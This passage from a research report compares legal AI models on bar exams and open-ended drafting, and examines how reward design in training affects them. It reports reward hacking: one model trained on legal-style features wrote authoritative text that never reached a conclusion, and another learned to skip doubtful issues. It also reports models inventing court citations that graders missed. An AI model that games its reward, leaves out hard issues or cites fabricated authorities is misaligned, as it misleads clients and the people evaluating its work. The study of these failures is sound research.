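The legal models rank in a fairly similar order on multiple-choice and open questions. The rank correlation between the two formats is 0.75 with four answer options, 0.71 with sixteen and 0.93 with thirty-two. Among the ten medical models that Warner and colleagues tested in both formats, it was 0.24. The agreement in law comes largely from the top and bottom of the table, where Gemini and Claude lead in every column and o3-mini is always last or close to it. In the middle, DeepSeek-V3 is third with four options and sixth on open questions. Each multiple-choice score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so several of these places could change by chance.

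Fan and colleagues also tested newer models. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.5 on the open questions and 41.2% on LEXam's main set of 16-option questions. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on that set and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4%, but the published results for open questions include neither model. GPT-5 has the highest score there, 70.2. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 55.4 on the open questions, 12 points below its predecessor. It was also weak on the open-ended medical tests, although it came first on the medical tests that a program can mark.

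### What four options give away

The special set also comes close to measuring how much a short list of options helps the model. Each question has five statements about the law, and the model must pick the exact combination that is true, such as "only the first and the fourth". Each statement can be true or false, so there are 32 possible combinations. The 32-option version lists all of them, while the four-option version leaves out 28 wrong ones.

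The seven models' average accuracy fell from 58.2% with four options to 25.0% with thirty-two, a drop of 33 points. Medical models lost a similar 31 points when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options, although the seven models here were still choosing from listed options, not writing answers.

Blind guessing among four options explains about 19 of the 33 points (75.0 ÷ 4), by the same calculation as for the medical models. Partial knowledge probably explains most of the remaining 14 or so, because a model that can tell the second statement is false can rule out every option that includes it.

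Partial knowledge also explains how a model can get most legal statements right and still do badly on questions with 32 options. If it judges each of the five statements correctly 76% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right only 25% of the time (0.76⁵). The same applies to a legal memo that covers five issues. An essay marker would give credit for the issues the model got right, but a client who acts on the memo may be harmed by the one it got wrong.

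### Lawyers mark the Japanese bar exam

The Japanese bar exam also has a multiple-choice part and a writing part. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, collected all 161 writing questions from 2017 to 2023. Human experts marked answers to 21 of them, the seven compulsory subjects in each of the last three years.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3 Opus each answered the 21 questions under three conditions, producing 189 answers. The models received the question alone, the question with sample problems and answers, or the question with both the samples and the text of the relevant laws. Seven members of a Japanese law faculty marked one subject each, giving every answer a single mark out of 100 that covered issue-spotting, legal analysis, application to the facts, structure and clarity.

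| Model | Question only | With samples | With samples and laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 |

The average was 25.6. In the real exam, a mark below 25 means automatic failure, and GPT-4o scored below 25 in every condition. Of the 189 answers, 162 were "poor" (41 or less), 17 "adequate", 10 "good" and none "excellent".

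The experts left comments on 104 answers, and these show what the samples improved.

| Complaint | Question only | With samples | With samples and laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong form, such as fragments in bullet points | 28% | 6% | 6% |
| Weak application of the law to the facts | 36% | 31% | 28% |

The models learned from samples how an answer should look, but the samples barely helped them use the facts. Giving the models the laws cut complaints about missing or wrong statutes from 34% to 17%.

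These low marks don't prove that models can pass the multiple-choice part of the Japanese exam and fail the writing part. An earlier study tested GPT models on the multiple-choice questions in 2023, before any of these three models existed. Comparing GPT-4o's 17 points in Japan with its 56.9 on LEXam is also unreliable, because the law, the language and the marking all differ, and the Japanese scale is strict, counting 42 as adequate. The three models are also old by now. Their successors may score much higher, though they are more likely to make the same kinds of error than to get the same scores.

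### How far lawyers agree when they mark

When given only the question, o3 scored from about 11 on the Civil Code to 51 on the constitution. A single expert marked each Japanese subject, so it is impossible to tell how much of that range comes from the difficulty of the subjects and how much from the strictness of the markers. Comparisons between models within one subject are more reliable because the same person marked all three models.

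LEXam's validation gives a rough idea of how much experts disagree when they grade legal answers. Its three experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by an average of 1.95 points on a 10-point scale. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.49. So the experts mostly agreed on which answers were better, but often gave the same answer quite different marks.

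Averaging several markers reduces the error. If two markers' scores correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k markers is

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between individual markers (r) is 0.70, averaging two markers' scores gives a reliability of 0.82, and averaging three gives 0.88. NCBE requires two graders for every written answer on the new US bar exam, and a senior grader settles differences. In the Japanese study, double marking would have required another 189 expert readings.

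Even trained graders vary in how they score. The Bar Examiner's *Regrading Essays and MPTs* describes some who are consistently generous or harsh and others whose standards slip as they tire. Olson suggests hiding already-marked papers in each grader's pile to detect this drift.

Essay scores depend on the choice of topics as well as the marking, and a candidate who writes six essays may be lucky with the topics. Case estimated a reliability of 0.67 for three hours of essays and 0.46 for three hours of drafting, against 0.81 for three hours of multiple choice. Bar examiners want 0.90 for a decision to pass or fail someone, which would take 13.5 hours of essays or 33 hours of drafting. A model can write hundreds of essays, so researchers can average out the luck of the topics, but the cost of expert marking has so far kept the number of questions small.

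Some researchers leave written work out of their results. LexEval, a Chinese legal benchmark, has 23 tasks, including four on legal drafting, which it originally scored by word overlap with a reference text. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LexEval* republishes results for the 19 multiple-choice tasks but excludes the drafting ones, because word overlap gives no threshold for a correct answer. Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether a draft gets the law right, since "the owner must pay" and "the owner need not pay" share most of their words.

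### Good prose and false authority

Written answers can also mislead the people who mark them. On an evidence question, Katz and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote slightly more than GPT-4 but missed one of the four conditions for letting an expert witness testify. It also discussed a rule the question hadn't asked about, while GPT-4 stayed on topic. On a drafting task about a marriage, ChatGPT produced a long, reasonable-looking answer that applied the wrong state's law. The researchers found these faults because they knew the law and had good answers to compare them with.

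False citations are hard to notice because they look like careful work. After the experts had finished, a Japanese law graduate checked every law and court decision mentioned in the 189 answers. A mention counted as false if the reference didn't match a real one or the quotation contradicted its source. Of 2,575 mentions of laws, 14.8% were false, compared with 66.9% of 441 mentions of court decisions. Statutes have fixed numbers and appear in many texts, which may be why models recall them better than individual rulings.

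The model with the most false citations did not receive the lowest marks. GPT-4o and o3 compared as follows when they received only the question.

| Model | Expert score | Laws and decisions mentioned | False mentions | False mentions per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.8 | 681 | 236 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 103 | 12 | 0.6 |

The experts scored o3 almost twice as high, although its answers contained about 20 times as many false references. Its analysis may well have been better in other respects. But only seven of the experts' comments mentioned invented sources, all on o3's answers, while the later check found 539 false mentions in o3's 63 answers across the three conditions. Comments were optional, so some experts may have lowered a score for invented sources without saying so. Even so, a lawyer reading for argument and structure can easily miss that a cited ruling doesn't exist.

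Marking rules determine how many marks such errors lose. Olson advises US graders to look for reasons to give credit and generally to ignore irrelevant material, and says they shouldn't expect essays to contain the citations found in the official analysis. These rules are fair to a candidate writing from memory in 30 minutes, who is unlikely to invent eleven authorities. But they could give a language model credit for an answer that a court would penalize. LEXam's instructions tell its judge models to deduct marks for false citations, but the judges rely on the professor's answer and what they learned in training, so they may miss a false reference that the professor's answer doesn't cover.

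Supplying the relevant statutes reduced the share of false references from 34.7% to 22.8% for o3 and from 14.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus. Practicing lawyers have those texts too, so the open-book condition is the more realistic test. With the statutes, o3 still gave six false references per answer, and the experts scored it almost the same as without them.

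## Legal models trained on checkable answers and tested on drafting and advice

Lawyers write contracts and memos and give advice, and no program can mark that work against an answer key. Developers have therefore trained legal models on the parts of legal work that have checkable answers. These models score higher on legal exams, in some cases by more than 15 points. It is mostly unknown whether exam-style training also improves drafting and advice, because the studies that measured open-ended work usually also rewarded such work during training.

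### What a program can check

| Task | What earns the reward | What the task leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question | The right letter | Finding the issue, which the question has already singled out |
| Yes-or-no question about a statute | The right word | Finding the statute, and the conditions attached to the answer |
| Reciting a statute | Word overlap with the official text | What the text means for a client |
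| Listing the articles that apply to a case | Overlap with the articles in the key | Why each article applies |
| Predicting a charge, sentence or court order | A match with the court's decision | The arguments that might have changed it |
| Citing sources in an answer | Overlap with the sources in the key | Whether the sources support what the answer claims |

For lists of articles, the usual reward is F1, which combines precision and recall. If the key has four articles and the model names three, two of them correctly, precision is two thirds and recall is one half:

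F1 = 2 × ⅔ × ½ ÷ (⅔ + ½) = 0.57

Making court decisions checkable also means dropping many cases. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, built a set of 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments in which the law fixes the outcome. They removed any judgment that mentioned damages, shares of negligence or compensation for pain and suffering, because judges have discretion over those. The data therefore excludes injured people's claims, although the likely award is probably the first thing they would ask a lawyer about.

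Training for LegalOne, a family of Chinese legal models, kept such cases but allowed a margin of error. A predicted prison term or fine gets a reward of 1 if it is within 10% of the court's figure and 0 otherwise. For a 30-month sentence, a prediction of 33 months gets 1 and a prediction of 34 months gets 0.

### Exam gains in LegalOne

*LegalOne* describes five RL tasks, which the models practise in order of difficulty.

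1. Recite a statute from its name or number, with word overlap as the reward.
2. List every provision that applies to a set of facts, with F1 as the reward.
3. Answer the 16-option questions about legal documents.
4. Predict a court's judgment, which a judge model compares with the real one.
5. Draft a document such as an indictment or a defence pleading, which earns reward against a rubric.

Before RL, the models were trained on about 100 billion tokens of text, 60% of it legal, and trained to imitate about 500,000 worked examples. The table shows what each stage added for the 8-billion-parameter model. JEC-QA consists of questions from China's national legal exam, and LexEval mixes many kinds of legal task.

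| Model | JEC-QA | LexEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, the general model | 44.6 | 60.1 |
| LegalOne 8B, worked examples only | 52.6 | 63.7 |
| LegalOne 8B, legal reading and worked examples | 56.4 | 68.3 |
| LegalOne 8B, with RL as well | 62.4 | 71.2 |

RL added 6 points on the exam questions, about a third of the total gain. In the two smaller models, it added less than 2 points.

The developers scored LexEval's open-ended drafting tasks with a judge model, Qwen3 235B, instead of the original word-overlap metric. Each arrow in the table runs from the general Qwen3 model to the LegalOne model of the same size.

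| Size | JEC-QA | LexEval drafting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 28.1 → 41.2 | 51.5 → 55.6 |
| 4B | 39.6 → 55.7 | 59.2 → 63.5 |
| 8B | 44.6 → 62.4 | 60.7 → 69.0 |

Each point gained on the exam came with between a quarter and a half of a point on drafting. This ratio doesn't measure how much exam training carries over to drafting, because the fifth RL task rewarded drafting directly and the legal reading could have improved both scores. Scoring the models on drafting just before that task would come much closer to measuring it. The judge may also have favoured LegalOne, since a model from the same Qwen family as the judge wrote some of LegalOne's training text. A version of the judge itself got the highest drafting score in the comparison, 73.5.

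RL on legal data, which contained no mathematics, also raised the 8B model's score on 500 math problems from 65.6 to 73.2. The developers credit the strict logic that legal tasks require. The rise could also come from the model getting better at stating a final answer, which raised scores in medical exam training.

### Learning to search from an answer key

Unlike exam candidates, lawyers can look things up. *LRAS* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to decide when to search the web. When given a search tool, a model without this training used it on only 202 of the 705 exam questions it had previously answered wrongly, and searching corrected 58 of those answers.

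The models imitated 2,675 worked examples, just under half of which included a search, then trained with RL on questions they still got wrong more than half the time. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the right format, a little less for a correct answer in the wrong format, and a small amount for good format alone. Although searching earned no reward, the share of questions on which the 4-billion-parameter model searched more than once rose from under 3% to 49.7%. The model probably learned to search because it could seldom earn the reward on hard questions without searching, much as Doctor-R1 learned to question patients when its reward depended only on the diagnosis.

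The 4B model's average score on four Chinese legal test sets rose from 45.2% to 59.6%, and the 14B model's rose from 58.9% to 67.5%. RL accounted for 3 to 4 of those percentage points at each size, and imitation accounted for the rest. Some of the gain comes from having search results, which an untrained model could also use if a developer provided them.

Zhou and colleagues' results don't show whether training improved legal advice. One of their four test sets, DISC-Law, includes 300 open-ended items on legal consultation and judgment prediction, which a judge model marks, but they report a single score for these and the multiple-choice questions together. That score rose from 66.6% to 75.7% for the 14B model. They also left LexEval's drafting tasks out of their tests.

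Other legal models use more elaborate rewards but are tested in similar ways. Cai and colleagues included a judge model's assessment of the reasoning in the reward for Unilaw-R1, and tested the model on 800 exam questions. *LegalΔ* (2025) adds a bonus for reasoning that contributes information beyond a direct answer. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, its 14B version averaged 57.1%, slightly less than the general-purpose Qwen3 14B without legal training. As with medical models, the choice of base model can matter more than the specialised training.

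### Rewarding citations and legal style

Citations look like a good compromise because they are checkable and lawyers need them. In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions on Thai commercial law in their own words from ten retrieved passages of legislation. The citation reward depended on the format, on citing only sections that the model had received, and on F1 against the correct sections. Another reward covered the answer itself, which was scored by a large judge model in one version and by a program that measured its similarity in meaning to a reference answer in another.

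GPT-4o scored the final answers on how much of the reference answer they covered and whether they contradicted it. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Citation F1 | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| SFT | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| RL, answer scored by a judge model | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| RL, answer scored by similarity | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

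SFT greatly improved the citations but not the answers, so a model can learn to cite the right section without explaining it better. The RL versions did improve coverage, but their reward was partly based on the answer. The similarity reward raised coverage most but slightly lowered consistency, perhaps because two very similar sentences can state opposite conclusions.

Rewarding a model for citations without checking them works much worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training with a reward for surface features of legal writing, such as citations, Latin terms and formal structure. Accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2% while the reward kept rising. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the trained model must have stopped answering most questions. It had learned to write long, authoritative-sounding text that never reached a conclusion.

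*LexReward* (2026) is more careful, using separate rubrics for style, legal elements such as facts and statutes, and the order and correctness of the reasoning. RL with each resulting reward model improved the quality that model measures, which again shows that training on a standard raises scores on it.

### Why a model might learn to skip hard issues

Lee and colleagues tested a reward that combines a checkable result with credit for the reasoning. They had a language model turn each Korean judgment into a tree of issues, from the main claim down to disputed facts. A model reads the facts and predicts the outcome, and its reply earns up to 10 points:

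score = 5 if the final order is right + 2 × share of issues covered + 3 × share of issues decided correctly

Suppose a case has six issues below the main claim. A reply that gets the order right, discusses three issues and decides two of them correctly earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points. Two groups of licensed lawyers applied these criteria to the same 44 replies and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4.1 scored highest of twelve models, with 5.71 points.

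RL with this score made Gemma 3 4B better at predicting orders and deciding issues, but its replies covered fewer issues, even though the score never deducts points for raising one. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a wrong conclusion on a minor issue carries through to the final order and does more damage than leaving the issue out, so the model learned to avoid doubtful points. A client needs a memo to cover those points because the other side may raise them.

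Giving the model relevant statutes and cases improved all three parts of the score without any training. In this experiment, a copy of the model rewarded only for the final order, the checkable result, did worse than the rubric-trained copy, even at predicting final orders.

### From Victorian criminal law to American housing

If exam keys cover too little and models can game surface features, developers can train a reward model to recognise good legal answers. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, started from 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. Four language models answered each question from retrieved passages, some of which lacked the necessary evidence. A judge model labelled the answers, and the researchers paired better ones with worse ones, treating declining to answer as better when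 the evidence was missing.

They refined general models on these pairs and 1,600 others on general subjects, training them to score the better answer in each pair higher. They then tested the refined models on US law, with yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes and multiple-choice bar questions. The table shows how often each model scored the right answer above a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%.

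| Model | Housing statutes | Bar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 54.2% → 70.4% | 56.4% → 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.8% → 55.4% | 54.7% → 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 50.8% → 53.0% | 60.7% → 61.5% |

Ministral's gain of 16.2 points on housing is too large to be chance, but most of it came from correcting a bias toward "yes". Before the refinement, the model preferred "yes" almost every time, so it was right on all the questions whose answer was yes and on 0.3% of the others. Afterwards it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the others. These figures don't quite reproduce the overall score of 70.4%, so they may come from a slightly different set of questions.

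The 4.3-point gain on bar questions is much weaker evidence. The bar scores and their margins of error are all consistent with a test of 117 questions, on which 4.3 points would be five more correct answers. The two Qwen models barely changed on either test.

The result suggests that the skill of checking an answer against a supplied text can carry over from one country's law to another's, at least for one model. It is weaker evidence that legal knowledge or reasoning carries over, because the gain was small on bar questions, which require weighing several plausible conclusions. The skill may not be specifically legal. On the Victorian test, refinement on the general pairs alone raised Ministral's score from 59.3% to 67.6%, while the original legal pairs alone raised it only to 61.9%. The legal pairs became more useful after the researchers rewrote answers so that length no longer indicated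 which one was better.

Franzone and colleagues did not test whether the refined models themselves write better legal answers. A reward model that picks the right bar answer 61% of the time would also give a model in training the wrong signal about four times in ten.

### Thomson on the bar exam and on lawyers' own questions

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes models from Thomson Reuters, the legal publisher and news company. The company's researchers gave two general Qwen models further pretraining, preference training and RL. For the specialist-written queries in the table, legal experts wrote requests that reflect their daily work, including drafting and questions about documents. Judge models grade most of the replies against rubrics.

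| Test | Large model: before → after | Small model: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| US bar exam (multiple choice) | 86.8 → 90.8 | 80.1 → 83.4 |
| LEXam, English, four options | 83.5 → 82.9 | 75.8 → 72.2 |
| Specialist-written queries | 86.7 → 89.2 | 82.6 → 90.2 |
| PRBench, hard legal questions | 29.2 → 31.6 | 26.9 → 31.4 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 → 85.7 | 69.5 → 73.4 |

The large model gained 4.0 points on the bar exam and 2.5 on the specialists' queries. The small model gained 3.3 on the exam and 7.6 on the queries, so only the large model improved more on the exam.

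Neither result shows how exam training affects advice, because Thomson's legal rewards came mostly from judge models with rubrics. The RL queries belong to the same family as the test queries, and the published list of rewards includes none for bar questions, so in effect the queries were the trained format and the bar exam was the untrained one. Bar scores still rose, possibly because of the extra pretraining, but LEXam scores did not.

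The rubrics used in RL have four to six criteria, each marked from 1 to 7, and the reward depends on the geometric mean of the marks. Marks of 6, 6, 6 and 1 have a geometric mean of 3.8 and an ordinary average of 4.75, so one serious weakness lowers the result more than it would with an ordinary average. The judge marks the quality of the reasoning but not whether the law is right, because it cannot look the law up. Separate rewards come from checking claims and citations against documents.

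### Rubric tests and lawyers' preferences

PRBench and the Harvey benchmark are designed to test professional work more directly than a bar exam does. Experts wrote PRBench's questions and rubrics, which cover high-stakes professional reasoning. In the Harvey benchmark, models work as agents on long legal tasks. Chen, Parker and colleagues tested leading models from the first half of 2026 on both.

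| Model | Bar exam | PRBench, hard legal | Harvey benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.9 | 29.3 | 55.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.7 | 31.5 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6 | 31.3 | 76.1 |
| Thomson, large | 90.8 | 31.6 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.3 | 28.6 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 86.8 | 29.2 | 70.6 |

Of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best bar exam score and the worst score on the Harvey benchmark. In NAVER's medical results, it likewise had the best exam score and the worst HealthBench-Hard score. The rank correlation between the bar exam and the Harvey benchmark is about zero across the six models, but it would be 0.7 without Gemini. On PRBench, all six models are within 3 points of one another, and the comparison has no scores from lawyers to show what 30 points means.

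One test of research reports measures separately how much a model covers and how well it supports its claims. Specialists, typically with more than ten years' experience, wrote 53 legal research questions and listed the points a good report must cover. The large Thomson model covered more of these points than its base model (87% against 82%), but the share of its claims supported by its sources was no higher (83% against 85%).

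Ratings by practising specialists showed a similar pattern. Thirty-five attorney editors wrote 2,009 legal requests and compared two anonymous replies to each, one from Thomson with access to legal databases and one from an OpenAI or Anthropic model with web search. The editors preferred Thomson in 54–64% of comparisons, depending on the competitor, and the competitor in 26–33%. Thomson led by 5 to 10 points out of 100 on completeness and by 6 to 9 on usefulness, but on legal soundness it ranged from 1.2 points behind to 2.4 ahead.

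The databases probably explain much of that preference. When the editors compared the full system with a version that had only a news search, they preferred the full system for 57% of legal requests and the reduced one for 24%. They did not compare Thomson with its base model, so their ratings don't show what the training contributed. Finding out whether lawyers do better work with the system would take a trial in which some lawyers use it and others do the same tasks without it.

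### Why law has less evidence than medicine

Medical researchers have trained copies of one model on different answer formats and tested each copy on every format. They have also compared 13 released medical models with their base models. None of the legal studies has done either. LegalOne and Thomson come closest, but both rewarded open-ended work in training.

One reason is that there are fewer good legal models to test. The LegalOne paper leaves earlier legal models out of its comparison because they lag well behind general ones. The best tests are also harder to reuse. OpenAI published HealthBench's conversations and rubrics, but Thomson Reuters keeps private the 20 benchmarks its experts built for legal, tax and other professional work, which contain more than 11,000 items. This keeps the questions out of other models' training data, but it also means outside researchers can't run them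 before and after exam training.

Legal questions also tend to have several defensible answers, even when they look checkable. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers for the same legal principle, while each judgment cited only one or two of them. A program that checked citations against the judgment would mark most correct ones wrong, so the researchers did not score citations.

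Expert marking can settle such cases, but it is expensive. Lee and colleagues paid seven lawyers about $187 an hour, and marking 44 replies twice took them nearly 13 hours, or about $27 for each marking. At that rate, having a lawyer mark replies to a test the size of HealthBench once before training and once after would cost about $270,000. The lawyers only checked replies against a prepared list of issues, and assessing a full memo without one would take longer.
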